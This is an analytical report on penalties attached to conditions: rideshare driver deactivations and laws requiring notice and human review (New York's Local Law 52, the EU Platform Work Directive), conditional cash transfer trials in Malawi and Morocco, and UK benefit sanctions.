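A reinstatement does not always mean the original decision was wrong. Uber reinstated one driver in ABC7 Chicago's report who had been trying to get his account back since 2022. The company said it had banned him under an earlier policy, but still maintained that the dates on his vehicle inspection form had been altered, which he denied. To estimate the error rate, an independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

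### Surveys of drivers

Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation, surveyed 810 drivers in California. Two-thirds had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, according to Asian Law Caucus' *Unchecked Discrimination and Secret Algorithms Fuel Deactivation Crisis Among CA Rideshare Drivers* (2023). The figure was 69% among drivers of colour and 57% among white drivers, and 86% among those who spoke no English and 61% among fluent speakers. Of the deactivated drivers, 30% said they got no explanation. The groups did not explain in their announcement how they recruited people, but a campaign against unfair deactivations is likely to attract drivers who have been deactivated. The sample also included former drivers, as Mission Local notes, and some of them may have stopped driving because they lost their accounts.

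The New York survey covered only drivers who had lost access, so it cannot show how common removal is. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, collected nearly 350 responses, and a civil rights group analysed them. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports that 70% of those removed by Uber and 76% of those removed by Lyft got no prior notice. Of 154 who had appealed to Uber, directly or through a drivers' guild, 95% were still locked out. The survey may overstate how often appeals fail, because a union is likely to hear from drivers whose appeals have failed, and those who got back to work within a week have less reason to respond.

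Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas and interviewed 95 in Texas and 12 other states, covering delivery and shopping as well as ride-hailing. Its announcement, like the Californian one, does not describe how participants were recruited. It found that nearly half of the workers whom apps had automatically removed were later cleared of wrongdoing, which is closer to an error rate than anything in the other two surveys. However, only some of the workers had ever lost an account, so the figure must be based on few people.

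Uber's own figure is far lower. It told Khafagy that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* puts this at about 1,500 people, based on roughly 80,000 active drivers.

Uber's figure and the Californian one could both be accurate. Uber counted permanent removals over six months, while the Californian drivers reported any removal, however short, over their whole time on the apps. If 2% of drivers permanently lost their accounts every six months, a driver would have about an 18% chance of losing theirs within five years. Including temporary suspensions would raise that figure considerably, and each survey's recruitment method could explain much of the remaining gap.

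The share of drivers who get their accounts back varies even more. In Washington state, a drivers' union represents drivers who appeal their removal. *FareShare*, by Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025), reports that 80% of drivers who qualified for this help had their removals overturned. In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, claims success in 90% of the cases it opened in 2024.

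| Group | Share who got back on or were cleared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in Chicago's removal records, 2019 to July 2026 | About 3.5% | Walk-Morris |
| Drivers in the New York survey who appealed to Uber | 5% | Khafagy |
| 51 cases a Somali community group took to Uber in Minnesota, 2023 | About 12% | Uber |
| Automatically removed workers in the Human Rights Watch study | Nearly half | Human Rights Watch |
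| Washington drivers who qualified for union help, July 2021 to December 2023 | 80% | Rao and colleagues |
| Cases opened by the New York guild, 2024 | 90% | Khafagy |

The high Washington rate leaves out some of the cases that companies are least likely to reverse. Kent's list of exclusions under the state's current law includes sexual harassment, assault and deliberate fraud. The guild's 90% probably includes many minor cases. The guild says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, but Uber's figure for early 2025 implies at most about 3,200 permanent removals a year. Unless removals fell sharply from 2024 to 2025, many of the guild's cases must have been temporary suspensions or have come from other companies.

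### Working out what a removal cost

Drivers in Washington can recover lost earnings if their removal was unjustified. To calculate the amount, the union divides what the driver earned in the 12 weeks before losing access by 84 days, then multiplies the result by the number of days without access. A driver who made $8,400 in those 12 weeks averaged $100 a day, so a 60-day removal cost them $6,000 before interest. This method will undervalue the loss for anyone who was ill or on holiday for part of the 12 weeks.

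Getting the earnings records was the difficult part. Union staff photographed weekly statements on each driver's phone, which took 20 to 25 minutes, and the legal team then spent two or three hours copying the numbers into a spreadsheet. Some drivers could not open their statements because the company had locked them out of the app.

Rao and colleagues built FareShare to automate this work. The driver links an Uber or Lyft account, an outside data company retrieves the trip history within about a day, and a lawyer enters the removal date. The tool then calculates the lost earnings, adds 12% interest and produces a report for arbitration. Linking an account took two or three minutes when it worked, and producing the report took about two.

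In a three-month trial from the end of December 2024, 122 people signed up and linked 178 accounts. The tool failed to retrieve data from 35 of these (20%), mostly Uber accounts. Staff continued to take screenshots as a backup. Lawyers also found uses for the data beyond lost wages. In one case, they used location records to confirm a trip that the company had left out of its figures. The trial measured time saved, errors and ease of use, but not whether drivers recovered more money.

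When drivers signed up, Uber sometimes emailed them a security warning about a login from Chicago, though they were in Seattle. Some drivers feared this would get them locked out, and union staff had to reassure them. Their fear was reasonable, given what happened to Hardin after he logged in from a new phone.

### Drivers who keep their accounts

The threat of removal also affects drivers who never lose their accounts. Workers told Human Rights Watch they lived in near-constant fear of being removed. In the Californian survey, 43% of drivers had experienced sexual harassment on the job. Half of the drivers who reported racial bias from a customer said the customer had also filed a complaint against them. A driver who objects to abuse or ends the trip early risks such a complaint, so saying nothing until the passenger gets out may seem safer. One in four drivers had received a low rating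 after enforcing COVID mask rules.

The threat of losing an account can encourage dangerous driving. JC Muhammad, a Chicago driver, told NBC Chicago that he lost his account in 2021 after a complaint from a passenger who had asked him to break several traffic laws. Other drivers who hear this story have a reason to agree to similar requests. This evidence is weaker than the sensor data on driving quality because it relies on drivers' reports of what passengers did and why. It shows that many drivers have a reason to put up with unsafe passengers, but not how often they do so.

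Fear of removal may also discourage drivers from organising. Tia Koonse of the UCLA Labor Center told Walk-Morris that removing one driver could be enough to stop others from joining a union. This could happen even if the company didn't intend it, because drivers who don't know why a colleague was removed may suspect it was for organising.

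## Laws requiring reasons and human review before removal

In most places, the company that closes a driver's account also decides the appeal. Some governments have tried to change this by limiting the reasons for a removal, making companies explain their reasons, or requiring a person to make the decision. New York City passed an especially strict law in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to take effect. The European Union requires member states to put its own rules into national law, but most missed the deadline of 2 December 2026.

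### New York's Local Law 52

City Council member Shekar Krishnan introduced the New York bill in 2024. At a hearing that September, he said it would shift the burden from drivers to the companies, which would have to justify each removal (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Krishnan explains Intro 276 to protect drivers from unfair deactivation*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams vetoed the bill, expecting it to create an expensive bureaucracy. The Council overrode the veto by 46 votes to 5.

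*NYC Council Introduction 276* (intro.nyc, 2024) would allow Uber and Lyft to remove a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason, or because another law required it. The companies would still write their own rules of conduct, but they would normally have to try milder discipline before closing an account. An economic reason would mean a fall in sales or profit in the previous quarter, or a decision to leave the city. When removing drivers for an economic reason, the companies would have to start with the newest and give 120 days' notice.

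For most other removals, the notice period was 14 days. Draft rules in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) would require the notice to identify the trip by date and time, describe the driver's conduct and the passenger's complaint, name the rule broken, and explain how to respond. Within five days of closing the account, the company would have to send a final notice and a packet of records, including three years of weekly earnings. The Washington drivers' union had to copy earnings data of this kind from screenshots.

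A removed driver could first ask the company for an informal resolution, which was meant to take 15 days. The driver could also bring a private claim or complain to the city, which would take the case to a separate city tribunal. Uber and Lyft drivers have generally agreed to arbitration, so the city expected almost all private claims to go to arbitration forums that the companies had chosen. A driver who won could get the account back, with back pay. If the company had a valid reason for the removal and its only mistake was in the notice, which it then corrected, the driver would stay removed, but the city could seek $500 for the driver.

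The companies could skip the notice period for account sharing, repeated fraud and "egregious misconduct", such as violence, sexual assault or discrimination. So Gregory Hardin, the Chicago driver who lost his account after buying a new phone, might have lost it just as quickly under this law. Uber could have withheld its methods of detecting fraud, but it would have had to give him detailed reasons and defend them to someone outside the company.

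Drivers removed between 28 July 2019 and 27 July 2026 would also have a year to ask for their accounts back. The company would have 30 days to reinstate the driver, explain the removal or, if it was not taking on new drivers, offer a place on a waiting list. Uber and Lyft objected that they might have to take drivers back just because they had not sent a notice that no law required at the time. To address this, the draft rules excluded back pay for old removals and made allowance for records that a company had routinely destroyed. A driver could still argue that the original removal had lacked just cause.

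### Why the judge blocked it

On 21 July 2026, Judge Gregory Woods granted Uber and Lyft a preliminary injunction that stops the city from enforcing the law while their lawsuits continue. He based the decision on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which restricts laws that interfere with existing contracts. A law that substantially impairs contracts can still be valid if it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose.

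Judge Woods found that Uber and Lyft were likely to show that the law substantially impairs their contracts with drivers, according to *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026). They were also likely to show that it "protects a narrow class of drivers" and does not advance a broad enough public interest, according to the ruling quoted in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice* (Wiessner, 2026). These are predictions about the outcome of the case, so the city could still win.

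The size of this class depends on who is counted. Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion piece against the law, cites Woods as noting that Uber removed only about 1% of its drivers. If Lyft did the same, the total would be just under 900 people. But Uber warned in its complaint that over 12,000 drivers removed in New York since July 2019 could ask for reinstatement, according to Quartz (2026). In a statement quoted in Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026), Krishnan counted all of the almost 100,000 drivers who work under the threat of removal.

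Krishnan's count makes more sense as a measure of who benefits. A rule against unfair removal also helps drivers who never lose their accounts, because it gives them less reason to tolerate abuse or give in to a passenger's dangerous request. But a law can help many drivers and still interfere too much with contracts, so this benefit does not settle the legal question.

Reason also objects to the cost of enforcement. The injunction halted plans for a $73.4 million compliance office with hundreds of staff. That is more than $80,000 for each of 900 drivers, although the office would also have handled complaints about the much larger number of past removals.

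The New York Taxi Workers Alliance called the ruling "misguided", and the city said it "respectfully disagrees", according to Ground News' *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*. The dispute is now before the Second Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions and workers' advocates have asked the court to lift the injunction. It was still in force on 6 November, according to Lebowitz's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026).

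The outcome may also affect delivery workers. On 28 October, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop a similar New York law that covers them and is due to take effect in January 2027. Instacart said it had removed around 5% of its workers in the past year, or about 600 people by Lebowitz's calculation. Amazon put its rate at around 2.9%, or about 2,100 people.

Seattle has done better in court so far. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sided with the city against Uber and Instacart, which had argued that its removal law violated their freedom of speech, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. Uber also made a free-speech claim in New York, because the law there would force it to share passengers' comments with drivers. The Seattle decision may help New York against that claim, but not against Woods's reasoning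 about contracts.

### Whether notice endangers passengers

The injunction does not establish that notice is dangerous, because a law can violate the Contracts Clause without endangering anyone. The companies argue that notice is dangerous, and Uber says that 14 days would give a driver time to retaliate against the passenger who complained (Stempel 2026, *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law*). Uber also says that more than half of its removals in 2025 were for safety. Ground News reports the companies' claim that safety and fraud together account for more than 92% of removals.

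On 1 June, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits in a nationwide case accusing drivers of sexual misconduct. The problem is serious, but the lawsuits are weak evidence against the notice period, because the law let companies remove a driver immediately for sexual harassment or assault. The share of removals made for safety has the same limitation. Judging the danger would require knowing how many of the drivers removed for safety would have fallen outside the exceptions and kept driving for two weeks.

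Reason points out that the law's exception covered egregious misconduct, defined in terms of "imminent danger", and that the Council rejected broader wording about conduct that endangers others. A driver who often speeds is dangerous, but a court might not call the danger imminent. The city's draft rules would have reduced this problem by letting a company act immediately whenever it reasonably judged that a driver posed an unreasonable risk to safety. A company could also block any driver for up to 72 hours at a time while it investigated, as long as the blocks totaled less than 168 hours in a year.

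The burden of proof seems a harder problem than the 14 days' notice. Uber acts on uncorroborated reports of sexual assault. Under Local Law 52, it could still remove the accused driver immediately, but it might later have to prove its case to an arbitrator. If it failed, a dangerous driver could return with back pay. A lower standard of proof for reports of violence would protect passengers better than abolishing notice for everyone, but it would leave more innocent drivers without work.

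Uber's concern about privacy also has some merit. A driver who learns when a trip took place can often work out who complained, even if the company removes the passenger's name. The draft rules required companies to remove passengers' personal details from the comments and complaints in the packet of records, but the notices had to describe the trip and the complaint. A company could withhold details from these notices to protect a passenger's identity only if it reasonably believed that the driver would harm the passenger. Such harm is difficult to predict, and many passengers would want the protection without having to show that they were in danger.

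Fear of removal can also create risks. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of New York delivery workers, said in a statement quoted by Lebowitz that companies use the threat of removal to make couriers move faster. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These reports come from workers themselves, and neither they nor the companies' figures compare injuries or assaults with and without advance notice.

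### The European rules

In 2024 the EU adopted its Platform Work Directive, which covers all kinds of platform work, from food delivery to translation. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Three of the directive's articles deal most directly with removals.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, including the grounds on which an account can be restricted or closed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to overrule the systems' decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

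Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a contact person to discuss it with. If an automated system made or supported the decision to close an account, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

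Unlike Local Law 52, the directive does not list acceptable reasons for a removal. Instead, it relies partly on employment status. Platforms that control people's work must treat them as employees unless the platforms can show otherwise, and national dismissal law protects employees. For people who really are self-employed, the directive mainly improves how the platform decides.

Haász (2026), citing EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it.

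### What counts as a human decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives workers throughout the EU some protection without national legislation. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the software's recommendations, so courts have to decide how much that employee must do.

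On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that a specialist team had examined the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers in person about the accusations or made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. The court also held that Ola had to explain automated deductions from drivers' pay and its use of a score estimating the likelihood of fraud.

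The Amsterdam approach is useful for the disputed cases in Chicago, where Uber said a human reviewer had rejected a driver's genuine licence. Uber would need evidence that the reviewer understood the case and could reach a different conclusion, not just that someone had looked at the file. Even a qualified reviewer can make mistakes, however, and the judgment does not show how often careful human review would have changed the result.

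Companies now risk more by breaking these laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to remove drivers.

### Who pays while a dispute is open

A driver who eventually wins a challenge to a removal may still have lost weeks of income. Drivers often have car debt, and removal from one company can lead to removal from others, shutting them out of 80–85% of the market, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Zubin Soleimany, Staff Attorney from New York Taxi Works Alliance* (2024). The laws differ in how much of this loss the driver has to bear.

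| Process | Can the driver work during the dispute? | Who bears the cost of a wrongful removal meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Company appeal with no special law | Usually not | The driver |
| Local Law 52, ordinary removal | For 14 days | The driver after day 14, with back pay possible |
| Local Law 52, serious misconduct | No | The driver, with back pay possible |
| Local Law 52, removal before 28 July 2026 | No | The driver, with no back pay |
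| EU directive | Not necessarily | The driver, with correction or compensation possible |

A driver who earns $100 a day loses $6,000 if a wrongful removal takes 60 days to resolve. With 14 days' notice, the loss is $4,600. If a review under the European timetable corrects the mistake within two weeks, the loss is $1,400. A fast review can save a driver more than advance notice does, but under the European rules the company reviews its own decision. If it upholds its mistake, the driver keeps losing income until a court or another outside body intervenes.

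Notice protects a driver's income by letting them keep driving, which raises a safety objection. A company could avoid this by blocking the driver and paying their average earnings during the investigation, though neither law requires it. For 900 drivers at $100 a day, two weeks of pay would cost about $1.3 million. Some drivers who planned to quit might provoke a suspension to collect the money, so the scheme would need a time limit and perhaps a minimum period of past work. The company would still pay for a slow investigation, and it controls how long the investigation takes.

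Collective bargaining could secure reasons and human review before removal without a detailed statute. Illinois's 2026 law for ride-hailing drivers relies on bargaining and leaves room for a union to negotiate over removals. Drivers have to organise first, and those who fear losing their accounts may be reluctant to join.

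## Cash transfers with and without conditions

Ride-hailing companies threaten all their drivers with removal, so it is hard to know how drivers would behave without the threat. Researchers have run cleaner tests with cash transfers, which are regular payments to poor families. Many governments pay only if the family's children attend school. Mexico started the first of these programmes in the late 1990s, and more than 60 countries now have one, according to allAfrica.

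A conditional payment can raise school attendance in two ways. The family has more money, so it can better afford to keep a child in school, and it must send the child to keep receiving the payments. Comparing paid families with unpaid ones doesn't separate these effects, so researchers also need a group that gets the same money whether or not the children attend. If researchers assign families to the groups at random, any difference between the two paid groups comes from the condition.

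### The Malawi trial

In *Cash or Condition?* (2011), Baird, McIntosh and Özler compared conditional and unconditional payments in Zomba, a poor and mostly rural district of Malawi. They randomly assigned areas of about 250 households to conditional payments (46 areas), unconditional payments (27) or no payments (88). The participants were 2,284 girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were in school and had never married. Of these, 506 got conditional offers and 283 unconditional ones.

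The programme made ten payments a year in 2008 and 2009. Parents received between $4 and $10 a month, and the girls drew lots for a further $1 to $5 for themselves. The total averaged $10, nearly 10% of a typical Malawian household's consumption. In the conditional group, staff checked attendance every month and withheld the next payment from any girl who had missed more than 20% of school days. Her payments resumed once her attendance recovered. Girls in the unconditional group only had to collect the money. The programme also paid secondary school fees for the conditional group and gave the unconditional group an equivalent sum in cash.

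The attendance records were reliable. When staff held their own roll calls at a random sample of schools, the results matched the register at all but one. The girls' own reports were much less reliable and would have led the researchers to the wrong conclusion. They suggested that unconditional money kept girls in school longer than conditional money did, but their teachers' reports showed the opposite. According to the registers, 17% of unpaid girls who said they were enrolled in one term of 2009 never attended that term. The figure was about the same in the unconditional group but only about 8% in the conditional group, where girls knew that someone was checking.

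The table shows the main results, using teachers' reports for enrolment.

| Outcome | No payments | Change with conditional payments | Change with unconditional payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms enrolled, out of six | 4.8 | +0.54 | +0.23 (weak evidence) |
| School days attended in 2009, if enrolled | 81% | +8 points | +6 points (not significant) |
| English test, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.14 | −0.03 (not significant) |
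| Ever married by 2010 | 18% | −1 point (not significant) | −8 points |
| Ever pregnant by 2010 | 25% | +3 points (not significant) | −7 points |

Attaching a condition to the payments clearly raised enrolment, since unconditional payments raised it only 43% as much as conditional ones. The evidence that the condition improved English is weaker, and attendance over 2009 did not differ significantly between the two paid groups.

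The condition was also a cheap way to raise enrolment. Conditional payments of $5 a month, the smallest on offer, worked as well as larger ones. Without a condition, the programme would have had to pay parents more than $10 for the same effect. Larger conditional payments did not increase compliance, although under the compliance rule they should, because people have more to lose. The girls who still dropped out may have faced obstacles that a few extra dollars could not remove.

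### What happened to girls who dropped out

Almost none of the girls who were still in school in early 2010 had married, so the difference in marriage rates came from those who had dropped out. Among them, 47% in the unpaid group and 51% in the conditional group had married, compared with 25% in the unconditional group. Girls in the unconditional group kept their payments when they dropped out, while girls in the conditional group lost theirs just as they became much more likely to marry.

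Dropping out was not randomly assigned, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between whole groups. But about 40% of girls had left school in each of the unpaid and unconditional groups, so the marriage gap probably doesn't come from different kinds of girls dropping out. Money also seems to have had a direct effect. In the unconditional group, each extra dollar a month paid to the parents reduced a girl's chance of marrying by 1.7 percentage points.

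Baird and colleagues estimate that out of every 100 girls, about 61 would be in school with unconditional money, another 8 would be there only if the money were conditional, and 31 would leave either way. The condition therefore kept 8 more girls in school, while the 31 who left stood to lose their payments and got no more education.

The conditional group received 19% less money per girl than the unconditional group because girls lost payments when they missed school. This saved the programme money at the girls' expense. In most programmes, a saving of that size would more than cover the cost of checking attendance.

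### After the payments stopped

Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019), in *When the Money Runs Out*, followed up with the same young women in 2012, more than two years after the last payment. In the unconditional group, marriages and pregnancies had surged as soon as the payments stopped, and by 2012 these women were as likely to have married or had a child as women who had received no payments. Their children born during the programme seemed taller for their age, but this is hard to interpret because the payments also affected who had children and when.

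The condition's effects on girls who were in school at the start had also mostly faded. The researchers found no clear lasting gains in schooling or practical skills, and no effect on marriage. Most of these girls would have finished primary school without any payments, as 88% of the unpaid group did.

The lasting gains were among girls who had dropped out before the trial began. The programme offered them conditional payments only, and many went back to school. By 2012 they had completed 0.6 more grades than similar girls who got no payments. They were 11 percentage points less likely to have married, and had fewer children. They did not earn more or have better health. Since no one in this group got unconditional money, the trial cannot separate the effect of the condition from that of the cash.

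### Labelled money in Morocco

A cash transfer can be labelled for a purpose without being conditional on it. In *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2014) tested a transfer that the Moroccan government presented as help with education but paid whether or not the child went to school. Across the trial's 318 rural school districts, families received the labelled transfer in 80, a conditional transfer in 179 and nothing in 59.

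The payments were small, about $8 to $13 a month per child, or 5% of an average household's consumption. In the conditional districts, a family lost a child's payment for any month the child missed school more than four times. Days when the teacher was absent did not count. Teachers missed about 2.5 days a month and pupils typically missed another 1.1, so without this exemption an ordinary child would have come close to the limit.

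In both versions, parents signed up at the school with the head teacher. Posters showed children at their desks, with the words "So that your child's seat is not left empty".

After two years, 74% of children aged 6 to 15 in the unpaid districts were in school. Labelled money raised this by 7 to 8 percentage points, and conditional money by 5 to 6. Both sharply reduced dropout. The largest difference was among children who had left school before the programme began. In the unpaid districts, 15% of them were back in school, compared with about 27% with labelled money and 21 to 22% with conditional money. Among girls who had left, labelled money raised the share who returned by 11 to 14 points, while conditional money raised it by 4 at most.

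The condition added nothing partly because few parents knew about it. In the second year, only about 15% of parents in the conditional districts thought the money depended on attendance, compared with 12% in the labelled districts. Enrolled children already attended about 95% of the time, so few families lost a payment. Payments also arrived at least three months late, which made it hard to connect them with a particular absence. The Moroccan results therefore provide little evidence about how parents respond to a condition they understand.

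Benhassine and colleagues think the labelled money worked because parents took the programme as a sign that education was worthwhile. Parents in districts where families were paid rated their schools more highly and expected schooling to raise their daughters' incomes by more, although the programme had not changed the schools. The number of children who dropped out because they disliked school was also lower.

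Conditional transfers may have done worse because teachers, who unlike parents mostly knew the rule, did not bother to sign up children who seemed likely to miss too many days. Parents who did understand the condition may also have decided that their child could not meet it. Both explanations fit the finding that the condition did the most harm among the children least likely to be in school, but the researchers did not observe these decisions directly. If either explanation is right, some children lost out without ever breaking the rule, and a count of withheld payments would not include them.

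Dropping the condition barely changed the programme's total cost. The labelled version cost $3 less per child per year to run but paid out $4 more because no one lost money for absences.

### Does enforcement matter?

Taken together, other studies suggest that conditions have more effect when someone enforces them. Baird, Ferreira and colleagues (2014), in *Conditional, unconditional and everything in between*, reviewed 35 studies and found no statistically significant difference between conditional and unconditional programmes overall. But programmes that checked attendance and penalised absences raised the odds of enrolment by 60%. An earlier version of the review, *Relative Effectiveness of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers for Schooling Outcomes* (2013), found that programmes with no conditions, or with conditions nobody monitored, raised the odds by 18 to 25%. If 80% of children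 would enrol without payments, enforced conditions would raise this to about 86%, and the other programmes to about 83%.

Comparing results across these studies is weaker evidence than a trial, because most of them looked at only one kind of programme. According to Evidence Aid's *Cash transfer programme increase school enrolment in low- and middle-income countries* (2020), only four studies compared conditional and unconditional transfers directly. Programmes that enforce their rules may also be better run or pay more, which could explain some of the difference in results.

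Reviewers still disagree about how much conditions add to cash transfers. 3ie's *What works to improve school enrollment and attendance?* concludes that conditions improve school attendance, especially with close monitoring. The Transfer Project's *Impacts of Cash Transfers in Africa on Education* finds no conclusive evidence that conditional transfers work better than unconditional ones. Reviewers agree more that money helps by itself. *Unconditional cash transfers and child schooling* (2024) combines studies of 22 unconditional programmes in 18 countries and finds that they improved enrolment and attendance.

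Evidence from within a single programme avoids some of these problems. Benhassine and colleagues describe a Brazilian study in which children's attendance improved after their families received a formal warning, and improved further once the families began to lose money. They also discuss a trial in Burkina Faso that found no overall difference between conditional and unconditional payments. But conditional payments seemed to do more for girls and for children who were out of school, the opposite of the Moroccan result. The unconditional payments had no education label, so parents may have spent them on the children they already planned to educate.

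### The best case for a condition

The Malawi trial is the best case for conditions. Girls knew what they had to do, and most could do it. The registers were accurate, and a girl who fell short could get her payments back by returning to school. The required behaviour was also meant to benefit the girl, whereas a driver who accepts a badly paid trip to keep a Gold rating mainly benefits the company.

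The people who most need the money may be unable to meet a condition that most others can. In Malawi, girls who had a baby rarely stayed in school, so the attendance rule cut off payments to most expectant and new mothers. Better records would not have helped them, because the registers correctly showed that they were absent.

The benefit to the recipient is also less certain than the rise in attendance. Baird and colleagues found that cash transfers had at best a small effect on test scores. Morocco later expanded its programme, with conditions, to as many as 800,000 children a year. In *Learning Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, Gazeaud and Ricard (2024) found that the expansion reduced dropout but lowered test scores, because classes became larger and more mixed. By the end of primary school, classes had 3.6 more pupils and scores were 0.12 standard deviations lower, according to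 their article for allAfrica. Children can therefore meet every condition and still learn less if their school is overcrowded.

A programme could make only part of the payment conditional and give everyone the rest unconditionally, though neither trial tested this. In Malawi, $5 a month was enough for the condition to work, so a programme paying $10 could perhaps attach the condition to half of it. Girls who dropped out would still receive the other half, but it might be too little to delay marriage. The smallest unconditional payments, also $5 a month, had no measurable effect on marriage, although there is weak evidence that they reduced pregnancies.

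## Benefit sanctions in Britain and Europe

Many European governments make unemployment benefits depend on whether adults are seriously looking for work, which is much harder to check than a child's school attendance. Some researchers have interviewed claimants over several years, and others have used official records to estimate what happens after a benefit cut. Their findings on whether sanctions get people into work seem at first to conflict.

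### From a missed appointment to a cut

Britain's main working-age benefit is Universal Credit, run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It consists of a standard allowance plus extra amounts for needs such as housing and children. According to DWP's *Universal Credit sanctions statistics*, a Jobcentre adviser called a work coach sets out each person's tasks in a "claimant commitment". These tasks may include applying for jobs, attending appointments or updating a CV.

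If a claimant misses a task, the work coach asks why and refers the case to a decision maker. Payments continue until the decision maker rules that the claimant had no good reason. The claimant then has a month to ask the department to reconsider, and can go to an independent tribunal only after the department has done so.

A sanction usually takes the whole standard allowance, which is £13.90 a day for a single person aged 25 or over, but leaves the amounts for housing and children. People whose only duty is to attend interviews lose 40%. The government's guidance, *Universal Credit sanctions*, gives these durations for adults:

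| Level | Typical failure | First sanction | Repeat within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Missing an interview, for people with no other duties | Until they arrange a new one | The same |
| Low | Missing an appointment or a training course | Until they comply, plus 7 days | Until they comply, plus 14 or 28 days |
| Medium | Doing too little to find work | 28 days | 91 days |
| High | Refusing a job, or leaving one without good reason | 91 days | 182 days |

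A 30-year-old who misses an appointment for the first time and attends a new one three days later is sanctioned for nine days and loses £125. If they take 26 days to comply, the sanction lasts 33 days and they lose £459, which is more than a month's standard allowance (£424.90, according to Citizens Advice's *Check how Universal Credit has changed in 2026*).

A delay of 26 days is realistic, as it was the median in Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025), which examined 119 sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry. Webster reports in *Benefit Sanctions Statistics* (2026) that the typical low-level sanction in this sample lasted 36 days, eight days longer than the fixed penalty for a first medium-level failure. Missing an appointment can therefore cost a claimant more than failing to look for work. Of the 36 completed cases that went beyond reconsideration, tribunals upheld the sanction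 in only 5. These claimants had help from a law centre, so the result is not an error rate for all sanctions. The department publishes no appeal results for Universal Credit.

Claimants who cannot afford food or heating can ask for a hardship payment of about 60% of the standard allowance. It is a loan, and they can get it only after the first reduced payment and only if they are now meeting their requirements.

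In the year to October 2025, the department imposed 629,249 sanctions on 472,983 people, according to Webster. That autumn, about 5.9% of claimants who could be sanctioned were under sanction at any one time, as were 6.8% of those who had to search for work. About 58,000 new sanctions were imposed each month and 120,000 people were under sanction, so the average sanction must last roughly two months. A minority of very long sanctions probably raises this average.

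Officially, 90% of sanctions are for missing an interview or not taking part in one. Webster doubts this, because the figure jumped from 73% to 95% in two months in late 2018. Staff may have begun to record missed interviews because they are easier to prove than other failures.

### Interviews with claimants

*Final Findings Report* (Dwyer, 2018) presents the results of the Welfare Conditionality Project, a five-year study by six British universities. Starting in 2014, the researchers interviewed 481 people in England and Scotland, deliberately chosen from nine groups, including jobseekers, lone parents, disabled people, migrants, homeless people and offenders. They tried to interview each person twice more, at intervals of about a year, and reached 339 people a second time and 262 a third time.

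Of the 339 people who gave more than one interview, 241 saw no significant, lasting change in their employment, while 62 moved in a positive direction. Among Universal Credit claimants, there were 15 moves into work and 12 out of it. Lasting moves off benefits and into work were very rare, and people who made them usually credited personal help.

Many claimants described doing tasks only to avoid a sanction. They applied for jobs they had no chance of getting, because the work coach checked the number of applications. Dwyer calls this "counterproductive compliance", since it took time away from searching more usefully. Joy, a refugee who spoke fluent English, had to attend an English course and keep a daily diary of her job search. She found work after the Jobcentre referred her to an outside employment scheme, where an adviser suggested jobs she had not known about.

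People who lost benefit money described debt, unheated homes and worse depression. Harry, a man in his forties with depression, fell behind on his rent after a sanction and ended up sleeping on the street. Two years later he had stopped claiming and was relying on charities for food. Some low-paid workers gave up Universal Credit to avoid appointments that clashed with their jobs. A few people turned to burglary or drug dealing.

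One man said that a sanction had helped him. The Jobcentre had cut his payments because he had no hospital note after a suicide attempt. He was furious at first, but later said it had given him the push he needed to get a job. The sanction was wrongful by any reasonable standard, so even the clearest success in the interviews reflects badly on the system.

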